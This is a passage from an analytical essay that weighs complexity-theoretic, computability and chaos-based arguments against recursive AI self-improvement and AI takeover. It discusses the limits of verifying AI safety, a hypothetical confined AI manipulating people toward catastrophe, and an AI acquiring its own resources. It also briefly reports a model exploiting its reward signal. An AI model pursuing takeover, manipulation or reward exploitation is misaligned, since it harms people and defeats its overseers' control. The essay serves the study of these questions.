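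He also credited Walsh with pointing out that new kinds of computing, such as quantum computers, would avoid most complexity limits. Walsh claimed only that AI will probably run into these limits unless it uses machines beyond our traditional models of computation. He didn't say that such machines were possible or that they would remove the limits. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) surveyed proposals ranging from soap bubbles to quantum gravity and didn't believe that any would solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

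Yampolskiy's answer to Walsh on diminishing returns is mathematically correct but doesn't help his case much. Walsh had given an example in which an AI improves forever without ever doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. But this series takes more than 12,000 terms to reach 10 and about 272 million to reach 20. If each term were a generation of AI, intelligence would grow without limit but too slowly to count as an explosion.

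He was more persuasive on the difference between doing a task and improving one's ability to do it. Like Good, he argued that a machine better than people at everything would improve its successors, if improvement was possible. He conceded that this condition was speculative and called Walsh's point probably the strongest of the six. The condition is less speculative now that AI does a substantial share of AI research, at least for improvements of the size people were already making.

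### Objections to Gwern

In the Reddit discussion, from around 2016, Gwern had a long exchange with lazygraduatestudent, who studied complexity theory. The theorist agreed that worst-case results and constant factors were valid concerns, but said that many problems are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard. Airlines, for instance, put a lot of effort into scheduling flights and probably still don't find the best schedule.

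Another participant suggested that ciphers are unusually hard to break because people design them to be. The theorist thought this was backwards, because a cipher has to be easy to decrypt for anyone who holds the key. That requirement rules out most hard problems, so problems that arise naturally are often much harder than breaking a cipher.

None of this persuaded the theorist that AI was safe. Even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not be able to work out who would win from a random Go position with perfect play before the end of the universe. But an AI wouldn't need the answer, because it would only have to beat people, who can't work it out either. The theorist concluded that we shouldn't imagine a superintelligent AI as omnipotent, and might do better to imagine a very fast human who still couldn't read a well-encrypted message or predict exactly how the world would react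 to a political manoeuvre.

Gwern replied that attackers rarely have to break a cipher. The documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how the US National Security Agency got round encryption by hacking laptops and data centres, and an AI could do the same. He also disliked the argument that people can't solve the hard problems either, because if hard problems stop everyone at the same point, perhaps everyone is equally powerful, which is what he took Naam to be arguing. He was right that we can't infer who would win from a shared limit. Proponents also need evidence of a large gap in ability below the limit. Chess and Go provide it for board games, but evidence about politics or war has to come from elsewhere.

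The theorist's last point was that if designing intelligent systems is hard enough, even an AI as capable as a person might be bad at improving itself. People might take 50 years to build such an AI, which might then take 100 years to make its own design twice as good, even with much more computing power.

Another critic thought that Gwern had missed this point entirely. The critic was willing to grant that AI might outperform people at every task and benefit from small advantages. But a rapid climb to godlike intelligence seemed impossible to the critic, because designing each successive AI would be harder than designing the last. The critic also accepted that AI might be dangerous without such a climb, but considered that a separate argument.

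This objection is largely correct. The chain of reasoning that Gwern attacked ends in the claim that AI will make little difference, but Naam and Walsh mainly doubted runaway growth. Someone could reject every premise in that chain and still expect self-improvement to be slow.

Gwern separately objects that Naam's growth model gives each AI a fixed amount of computing. Suppose the hardware is fixed and the total work needed to reach a given level of intelligence grows with the square of that level. Each doubling of intelligence then takes four times as much work as the one before. An AI that is twice as intelligent might work twice as fast, so each doubling would take twice as long as the last. Intelligence would keep rising, as Gwern says, but its percentage growth rate would fall. To keep doubling at a steady pace, the AI would also have to double its hardware each time, and to speed up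 it would have to more than double it.

One reply to the critic was that AI could become very capable without many rounds of improvement. If people first build a clumsy AI of roughly human ability, and a much better design is within its reach, it might find that design in a step or two. This is possible, but it depends on whether such a design exists, which complexity theory doesn't settle.

Two parts of the chain therefore hold in a weaker form. Some important problems are hard in practice, and a more powerful agent can solve only slightly larger instances of the exponentially hard ones. The premises about rewards, long-run consequences and large numbers of AIs are not true in general. So Gwern rebuts the view that hardness makes AI unimportant, but he doesn't show that the loop would speed up.

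### The same limits apply to controlling AI

Hardness also limits people who want to predict an AI's behaviour or check that it is safe. To prove that a system never produces a harmful output, you may have to rule out every possible input, and there are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits. To prove that it is unsafe, you need only one input that leads to a harmful output, and you can check that input quickly. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that proving safety is coNP-complete for sufficiently flexible systems, so no fast general method can do it unless P = NP.

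*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) brings together several related results, including a 2017 result that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. In another, researchers constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contains a more general theorem that no single procedure that is infallible, covers every case and finishes in a reasonable time can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems.

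Critics who think that worst-case theorems limit what an AI can do should accept that the theorems also limit its overseers, perhaps more severely. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that the worst case is what matters most in AI safety, as it is in complexity theory. An AI looking for a better chip design can skip the difficult instances and settle for a good result, but someone who has to guarantee safety can't skip the one input that leads to catastrophe, which a hostile user may be searching for. Hardness could therefore raise the risk by making a capable AI much easier to build than to check.

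Safety researchers, however, can also use Gwern's ways around hardness. Yao explicitly assumes that a safe system must be safe on every possible input, but researchers could settle for less. He also makes the much stronger claim that safe AI based on machine learning is a logical contradiction, because teaching a rule would require examples that cover it completely. This is unconvincing because machine learning is useful for its ability to generalize from incomplete examples. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude that impossibility theorems based on the limits of proof rule out 100% guarantees. They note that a proof that nobody can always predict a smarter AI's actions still allows predictions that are imperfect but good enough.

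Yampolskiy doesn't find this very comforting, because he believes partial safety is impossible when the risk is existential. That seems too strict. Reducing the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would be worth a great deal even if nobody could prove the risk was zero. Developers could also choose designs that are easier to check, just as an engineer can choose proteins that are easy to fold, though they may have to give up some capability.

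An AI that builds other AIs also has a verification problem. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who points out that an AI might face a control problem if it switched on a more powerful one. An AI that wanted its goals to survive might refuse to build a successor it couldn't check, and hardness would then slow the loop down. But an AI that didn't care whether its goals survived, or a company in a hurry, could go ahead without checking.

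## Theorems said to rule out human-level AI or unlimited self-improvement

Theorems about routing or chip layout count against self-improving AI only if building a better AI involves solving such problems. Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on that assumption by proving theorems about AI itself. One group claims to have proved that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by machine learning. Others have derived limits on programs that rewrite themselves or learn from their own output.

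### A proof about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and that a machine could therefore think like a person in principle. But they deny that engineers can build such a machine in practice by training a system on examples of human behaviour.

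In the thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples at will, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each situation is a string of up to n bits, and for each one, some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. The task is to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that picks a human-like behaviour more often than random guessing would.

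This requirement is very weak. The margin over chance can shrink as situations get more complex, provided it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed power d. If half of all behaviours were human-like, with n = 100 and d = 2, a program that was right 50.01% of the time would meet it. Ingenia also doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, because its probability of success only has to exceed a similar threshold.

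The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast method for this task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you can sample strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and you must work out which of two cases holds. Either some efficient program below a given length predicts every label correctly, or no program below that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Although the two cases are very different, a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that telling them apart is intractable.

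Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method labelled strings in place of situations and behaviours.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

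If a perfect program exists, the learning method should beat chance on at least some of the attempts. If none exists, nothing it returns can beat chance noticeably. Checking whether any attempt beats chance would therefore almost certainly give the right answer, which would make Perfect-vs-Chance easy. Perfect-vs-Chance isn't easy, so Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues draw much broader conclusions. They say that any AI built in the next few decades or so will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it rigorously, and that it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building separate models of language, reasoning and perception wouldn't help, because combining them easily would mean solving the intractable problem. They regard the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since Ingenia has better data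 than any real engineer.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, found a gap in the first step of the reduction (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). The labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a fast process can generate. The reduction therefore needs a learning method that copes with all such patterns, while Ingenia only needs one that copes with human behaviour. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still be useless on those strings.

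Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that people have already done. Every step still holds if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. But neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would also rule out the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

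He compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfying formulas is NP-hard in general. If each of the formula's conditions involves only two variables, for example, a fast method always works. The proof shows that some patterns are hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

The lower-bound claim fails for the same reason. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle every pattern makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the first effect outweighs the second.

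Van Rooij and her co-authors reply that they allow only patterns that a fast process can generate, not every conceivable pattern. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has stressed this point in public as well as in the paper. The restriction makes sense if human thought is a fast process, but it is far too weak, because it still allows patterns full of strings that no person would ever produce.

To repair the proof, someone would have to identify some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. One candidate is that people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including some that scramble data so thoroughly that nobody could infer the rule from the results. Guerzhoy doubts this would work. Learning may become easy if the examples include the intermediate steps or the training data include code for the algorithm. If the examples leave out a secret key, learning is impossible,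 but other people couldn't predict the results without the key either, so an AI that failed at this could still be at human level.

The repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. For example, the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits images. Children probably have such biases too, because they learn to talk from far less language than a language model gets. They could hardly do this if human language were as hard to learn as an arbitrary pattern.

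Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail even Ingenia's low standard, and that anyone who thinks otherwise isn't testing them critically enough. Careful tests have found many differences between AI systems and people. But the formal standard is beating chance, and language models predict the next word that a person wrote far better than chance. Success at any particular size doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that AI will fail at the sizes people deal with.

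Even a sound proof would be little evidence that AI is safe, because an AI doesn't have to behave like a person to defeat one. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without any examples of human play. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must have a fast procedure that provably finds it. That is a fair demand of someone who claims certainty, but not of a forecaster who thinks human-level AI is likely.

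### Why short programs can be capable

An older group of arguments uses "complexity" in a different sense, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have very low complexity because one line of code can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it. Programs can be outputs too, so each program also has a Kolmogorov complexity.

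In 2008, people on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI and related subjects, discussed whether a limit on the complexity of a program's output rules out recursive self-improvement. A post in the thread *Is there a model for RSI?* listed, as one argument against it, that a machine can't output a machine more complex than itself. If program A prints program B without outside input, then A is already a description of B, so B can't be much more complex than A.

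Peter de Blanc pointed out, in a message that McCabe (2008) quotes in the same thread, that this isn't quite right. Suppose a machine copies itself and adds one to a model number in the copy's memory, and each copy does the same. The original will have infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given level, so some of the descendants must be more complex than the original. Yet they are no better than the original at anything, which suggests that complexity may be the wrong thing to measure.

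Matt Mahoney proved that the nth program in a self-improving sequence has complexity at most of order log n. In September 2008, in *A model of RSI*, he announced a self-improving program that he called "rather trivial", along with a draft paper that tried to define self-improvement rigorously. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes the definitions. A goal is a function that gives every output a score, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising as it runs for longer. A better program reaches a higher score in the same running time. In a self-improving sequence, each program outputs a better one.

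You can reconstruct the nth program by running the first to get the second, running the second to get the third, and so on until you reach the nth. This requires only the first program, whose length never changes, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n binary digits to write down. A million generations of self-improvement therefore add about 20 bits of complexity, and a billion add about 30. Yampolskiy took this to imply that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

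The bound is correct for a program that receives no input, not even random numbers. But it doesn't limit ability in the way Yampolskiy suggests, because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time. A short program can play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game, although it would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. Suppose it finished and stored the best move for every position in a table. A program that used the table could play perfectly and at once, but its Kolmogorov complexity would be hardly any greater, since the short program generates the whole table. The two programs would therefore score almost the same on Mahoney's measure, even though the first is too slow to be useful.

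In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that a closed system can't increase its Kolmogorov complexity (ignoring small additions like de Blanc's model number), but denied that it has to do so to become more capable. If the laws of physics fit into 500 bits, a program of about that length could simulate the universe and every civilization in it. A single planet would be more complex than the universe, because a program that outputs only the planet would also have to specify its location. Similarly, a program could make 10⁴⁴ simulated organisms compete and print out the winner. The winner could be very sophisticated, but it would be no more complex than the program. Changing the winner at random would increase its complexity fastest, but would probably kill it.

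These examples assume unlimited computing power, so they don't show how capable a short program could become on real hardware. One of the SL4 post's arguments for self-improvement uses a more realistic comparison, in which about 10⁷ bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn about 10⁹ bits. The brain gets the rest from experience, which an AI can have too.

Yudkowsky also considered a stronger version of the objection, based on Walsh's example of an undecidable problem, telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A program that can do this for all programs up to some size must itself be about as complex as the largest of them, which might suggest that an AI has to become more complex to solve more problems. Yudkowsky answered that complexity is necessary for solving all of those problems but not sufficient, since adding random bits to a program makes it more complex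 without helping it solve them. He also expected real programs to fall far short of the limit, and said he would be astonished if a Turing machine (a simple idealized computer) with 500 internal states could solve the problem for every machine with up to 50.

A later version of the argument, on Twitter, equates intelligence with accurate prediction and assumes that a better predictor must be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies that a bad predictor can be as complex as you like, because it takes information to describe all its peculiar mistakes. One commenter gave the example of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program could store a hundred measured positions and draw straight lines between them. Another could store the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and calculate the curve. The second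 program is both simpler and more accurate.

Other commenters found a version of the claim that is roughly true. If an AI were already the shortest possible program for its level of accuracy, it would have little or no room to write a better one without outside information. But the first AI that people write is very unlikely to be near that ideal. A more practical limit is that an AI can't learn facts it has no evidence about, such as someone's password or the result of an unpredictable experiment, just by thinking, so it has to gather more information.

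Yampolskiy's paper includes a still simpler argument that doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity. It holds that if an AI can create a successor that solves some problem, then the AI could already solve that problem through the successor, so no AI can create one more intelligent than itself. But this counts anything an agent eventually brings about as something it can already do. Yudkowsky parodies the reasoning by concluding that Einstein's mother must have been an excellent physicist. The outcome of a conflict depends on what an AI can do at the time, and creating a successor can change that.

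### Models that learn from their own output

The argument about closed systems has a practical version for language models, because developers can use text from one model to train the next. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) analyses many generations of such training. Each model learns from a mixture of fresh outside data and its predecessor's output, and the share of fresh data falls towards zero. In the original version of the paper, Zenil argued that such models inevitably degenerate, whatever their design, losing variety and drifting further and further from an accurate picture of the world.

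Variety disappears because every training set is finite. Suppose a model produces a certain kind of sentence once in every 10,000, and its successor trains on 1,000 of its sentences. Those 1,000 will probably include none of that kind. If the successor never produces one itself, no later generation can learn it from its predecessor. Drift happens because each generation's random errors enter the next one's training data, and nothing corrects them. Zenil notes that earlier experiments found this kind of degeneration, known as model collapse, in language and image models.

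How fast this happens depends on the amount of data. In a simple case that Zenil works out, each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N items from the previous generation's output. The chance that two random outputs differ then falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. After 100 generations, about 37% of the original variety remains if N is 100, and 99.99% if N is a million.

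Zenil originally concluded that a closed loop can't increase intelligence at all, so he argued that the singularity is not near unless AI systems learn to find explicit programs or equations that explain their data, which he calls symbolic model synthesis. The revised version is more careful, and shows that models don't necessarily collapse when the share of fresh data shrinks toward zero. Suppose fresh data make up 1/2 of the first mixture, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on. If each model reproduces its mixture exactly, the initial error falls to 1% of its size after 99 generations, when only 1% of the latest mixture is fresh. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error never goes away.

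The simplest and most useful result in the revised version is that a model trained only to imitate its predecessor can at best become an exact copy. To improve, it needs information that distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. Human writing is one source of this information, but there are many others. A chess program can generate all of its own training games because the rules determine who won. A theorem prover can generate its own conjectures and proofs if a proof checker rejects the invalid proofs, and a program that rewrites code can measure how fast the new code runs. Zenil now accepts that systems like these can improve with almost no human data.

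He also used to rely more heavily on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data can't add information about the world that wasn't already in the data. In the revised version, he accepts the theorem but points out how little it restricts. A large number determines its prime factors, yet finding them can take an enormous amount of work. An AI that got better at working out the consequences of what it already knew would become more capable without violating the theorem.

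Most AI research doesn't meet the assumptions of the closed loop, because researchers test new training methods and measure whether they work. AI systems can do the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that ran the later stages of training for a medium-sized language model. People chose the objective and the range of options, but the system then worked for several weeks without human intervention, proposing changes to the data and the training recipe, launching the runs and deciding what to keep. The resulting model came 8th out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, the internal score that the system was using kept reaching new highs while performance on the external target didn't improve. The system detected this and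 changed its search so that it no longer relied on that score.

Where outside checks are weak, results are closer to what Zenil's theorem predicts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which a model earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. It improved at first, then learned to exploit the reward, and its performance suddenly collapsed. In other research, models trained on their own feedback improved and then levelled off well below models that learned from correct answers. Chen and colleagues find that, across the field, self-improvement works best with proof checkers and other formal tests, and worst when a model assesses itself.

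Zenil's argument is still serious, though it is no longer an impossibility theorem. In an intelligence explosion, an AI would have to improve in many areas at once, including choosing research problems and judging results that no fixed test covers. The evaluation would have to improve along with the AI, and it isn't obvious what would keep it accurate. Chen and colleagues cite a case where evaluation went wrong. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts scored the best AI agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. Those scores proved too generous once reviewers could also examine the work behind the papers. But human scientists have the same problem, and they have improved their standards over time by checking ideas against experiments. The need for experiments may slow an AI down, but it doesn't limit how much the AI can learn.

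### Self-modification and the limits of computation

Another 2026 result concerns programs that modify themselves. It comes from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute given unlimited time and memory. The theory sorts problems into levels. The lowest level contains all the problems that some ordinary program can solve. Telling whether any given program will stop is a problem on a higher level. An "oracle", an imaginary device that always answers this question correctly, would solve it. But telling whether any given program that uses the oracle will stop is a problem on a higher level still, and the levels continue without end.

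Chien-Ping Lu's *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies this theory to AI. As Chen and colleagues describe the main result, no finite number of internal modifications can move a system up a level. For that it would need something like dependable access to an oracle. This is because a programmer could have included any finite set of changes in the program from the start, so an ordinary program that rewrites itself is still an ordinary program.

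Chen and colleagues say that this excludes the qualitative jump in capability assumed in stories about recursive self-improvement. But Good's argument doesn't depend on such a jump. An ultraintelligent machine only has to outperform people, and there is no good evidence that people can solve problems that no program could. As far as anyone knows, a beginner's chess program, the best human mathematician and a superintelligent AI would all belong on the lowest level, so Lu's result doesn't measure how far apart they are in ability.

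A related worry is that an AI might be unable to understand itself well enough to improve. Yampolskiy observed in 2015 that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and argued that a system would need all of its memory just to hold a model of itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to construct a program that obtains its own complete source code and simulates running it. So a program can inspect itself without paradox, but it couldn't learn what it will do from such a simulation any sooner than by doing it.

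Zhang and colleagues also revive an idea from the mathematician John von Neumann. He thought that machines below some critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that larger machines can build more complex ones, in a process that might become explosive. This does not contradict Mahoney's bound, because von Neumann meant a different kind of complexity, which he described as "the potentiality to do things".

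These theorems do prove one limit, that no procedure can decide, for every possible change to a program, whether the change is an improvement. A self-improving AI will therefore miss some good changes or accept some bad ones. It can still make progress by adopting only changes it can prove beneficial, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a "Gödel machine", or by testing changes and keeping those that seem to work. Current systems use testing, as human engineers always have.

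Zhang and colleagues suspect that current language models don't have enough access to their own workings to keep improving without outside help. That may be true of a model that edits itself directly. But people have made AI much better over the decades without a full description of their own brains or of the networks they were training, and an AI that designs its successors could do the same.

### Recursive does not mean unbounded

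Based on Lu's result, Chen and colleagues distinguish "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving". In Yampolskiy's example, a program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing, much like Chalmers's series of shrinking gains.

A limit that close to the starting point would reassure anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, but the theorems about self-improvement don't show how close the limit is. Mahoney's bound is a number of bits, which nobody knows how to convert into skill at research or strategy. Lu's bound covers every program that anyone could write. Yampolskiy, like Chalmers, thinks the physical limits on computing are probably far off, so self-improvement that eventually stopped would still appear to us to produce superintelligence.

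Chen and colleagues similarly concede, on behalf of the sceptics whose results they survey, that none of the theorems restricts what bounded self-improvement could achieve with people choosing the direction. Leading AI companies work roughly this way now.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), because some people use it to mean faster-than-exponential growth and others to mean growth without human involvement. METR instead asks whether better AI speeds up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Impossibility theorems don't answer that question, which depends on measured quantities such as how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. If AI improved itself from roughly human ability to ten times the output of the best human researchers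 and then stopped improving forever, that would be consistent with every theorem about self-improvement described here.

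## The case that the world is too unpredictable for an AI to take over

Some critics accept that AI may come to outperform people, but expect any attempt to take over the world to fail because the world is too hard to predict. Any AI, however capable, would have to act on predictions, and some of them would be wrong.

### Ball's argument

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, makes a detailed case for this view in his essay *2023*. The essay, published in March 2026, sets out ideas he formed in 2023. He defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. The more intelligent of two people finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds the same patterns faster. Ball is sure that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves by this definition, and he strongly suspects it will happen within a decade.

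Ball and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what a superintelligent AI could do. Yudkowsky has claimed that it could work out the theory of relativity from a few video frames of a falling apple, and has suggested that it could design a genetic sequence that would start a chain of molecular engineering powerful enough to take over the world. Ball doubts that intelligence can achieve this much, but says that if he thought an AI could get from today's knowledge to mature nanotechnology overnight, he would support a ban on AI development too.

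Ball argues that intelligence isn't the same as knowledge. He imagines a baby with an IQ of 1,000 growing up in ancient Greece with Aristotle as a teacher. He doubts that the child would invent all of modern science, because most interesting facts about the universe don't follow from first principles.

Ball's main example is a planet with mountains but no water. You know that it will soon acquire an atmosphere and rain, and you ask a superintelligent AI exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no computation could reach the answer faster than nature does, so you would have to wait. He takes this idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls it computational irreducibility. Ball thinks it can arise in any complex system, such as a cell, an ecosystem or an economy.

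People improve their understanding of such systems mostly by trying things out. Scientists run experiments and entrepreneurs start companies, and no amount of intelligence can entirely replace the time and money this takes. A lot of knowledge is also missing from the internet. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwanese law protects some of what it knows, and some of its expertise is spread across the organization, so no single employee has all of it. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly argued that knowledge is scattered through society.

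Ball concludes that an AI would fail to take over even if it wanted to and no special safeguards were in place to stop it. It would need capital, have to deal with complex systems and discover hidden knowledge, and keep running into human oversight. His confidence comes from the combination of these obstacles rather than from any one of them.

He thinks extinction or enslavement by AI is highly unlikely, and too unlikely to justify banning AI development, but he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He expects malicious use to cause deaths, perhaps on a catastrophic scale, and says he doesn't know what will happen to jobs. He is fairly optimistic about giving AI systems good values, but admits that nobody knows how well current methods will work on much more capable systems.

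### What irreducibility rules out

Some processes have shortcuts. To find out what day of the week it will be in a million days, you can divide by seven and use the remainder instead of counting through the days. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that many processes have no shortcut, including some that follow very simple rules, so the only way to find out what they will do is to carry out the computation step by step. He derives this from his own principle that almost all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computers. He concludes that a brain or a supercomputer can't generally predict them in fewer steps. The principle is unproven, but there are many systems for which nobody has found a shortcut.

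Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but a computer can go through those steps much faster than nature does, which is how forecasters simulate next week's weather in a few hours. Ball's claim that you would have to wait 50 years holds only if no computer could track every raindrop and grain of soil, and if the small errors in a coarser simulation would grow enough to make it wrong.

Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features you can predict without following every step. For example, water on the dry planet would run downhill and collect in basins, so a map of the mountains would show where many of the large rivers and lakes were likely to form. Ball excludes answers like this by asking for exact positions, but they could still help someone decide where to build a port.

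Like NP-hardness, irreducibility also limits people who want to control an AI. Wolfram argues that if an AI's behaviour is irreducible, nobody can guarantee that it will never do anything bad, and that the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to give up some of the AI's computing power. He expects AI systems to run much of the world in ways that people can't readily predict, with occasional surprises comparable to a hurricane or an ice age.

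### Why better measurements buy so little

Chaos theory gives the critics a more precise argument. In a chaotic system, small errors in measurements of the present grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 1. If your first measurement has an error of 0.001, you get about ten days of useful forecasts, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. With an instrument a thousand times better, the error starts at 0.000001 and you get about twenty days. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only about ten days.

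Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that prediction has limits for any intelligence, even one with unlimited computing power. Measurements can never be perfect, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. They say that weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the machine's disks. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million, to the size of a disk.

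The human brain may be the most important case. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, considers a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in factories that can kill everyone. Chaos makes this plan unrealistic, because some step would be impossible to predict. Networks of neurons can also be chaotic, and errors in predicting them typically grow substantially in less than a second. Where a brain behaves this way, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon stop matching the original. An AI therefore couldn't reliably choose its words by testing them on a simulation of the person it wanted to manipulate.

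But con artists use rules of thumb about what people tend to do, without simulating their victims' neurons, and an AI could do the same. AI Impacts suspects that the limit on persuasion is fairly low. It suggests comparing that limit with the most effective brainwashing people have managed, but didn't make the comparison. An AI that contacted a million people would also only need to estimate how many would comply, not how each person would respond. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, though in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

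### Can an AI make itself better at prediction?

An AI might hope to overcome its errors by improving itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that this would be difficult. He started from an equation in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence I grows at the rate

dI/dt = O / R

where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If O grows in proportion to intelligence and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that R might also rise with intelligence, for example because a system makes the easy improvements first. If R rises linearly, the rate of growth levels off and intelligence eventually grows in a straight line.

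This rules out an explosion in the long run, but intelligence can still grow a lot first. For illustration, let O = I and R = 1 + I/10, with time in years and intelligence starting at 1. Intelligence then takes 3.2 years to reach 10, compared with 2.3 years if R had stayed at 1. It takes 14.5 years to reach 100, compared with 4.6.

Benthall then looked at prediction, which he considered part of every kind of intelligence. He modelled the AI as a Bayesian reasoner, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, and updates it as data arrive. Such a reasoner can improve in four ways:

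- **Accuracy:** It can do the updating more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed:** It can find faster algorithms, but its hardware sets a maximum.
- **Prior:** It can't improve its prior intelligently, because learning from data is already part of updating.
- **Data:** It can always use better data, but has to get them from the outside world.

He concluded that to predict better, a system would mainly need more hardware and data, and that the difficulty of getting these could prevent an intelligence explosion. He called this "not a decisive" argument.

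Benthall identifies real limits but doesn't show that any AI is close to them. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard in general, so practical systems rely on approximations, and better algorithms could improve these for a long time. The argument about priors applies to a single reasoner, whereas an AI that designs a successor can try several sets of built-in assumptions and keep the one that predicts best, as people did when they developed neural networks for images. Benthall's point about hardware and data is stronger, since an AI can't produce either just by thinking. But AI companies keep buying more of both, and a capable AI could help them or try to get its own.

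### Steering without forecasting

A more basic reply is that you can often control a system you can't predict. In the earlier example, where errors double every day, forecasting the system 100 days ahead would require measuring its present state to about one part in 10³⁰, which is hopeless. But if you can measure it every morning with an error of 0.001 and push it back on course, the error grows to only 0.002 by the next morning, when you measure and correct it again. You can keep this up for 100 days, or for years, with the same instrument.

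Good pinball players do something similar. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time among the disks. In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. Another commenter gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems contain a chaotic plasma that would otherwise disperse in milliseconds. The commenter argues that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another, so a controller that reacts fast enough can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions.

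A planner can also avoid relying on the unpredictable parts of the world. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that an AI asked for plans would produce ones that don't depend on predicting those parts. In pinball, for example, someone who cared only about the score could open the machine and change the score.

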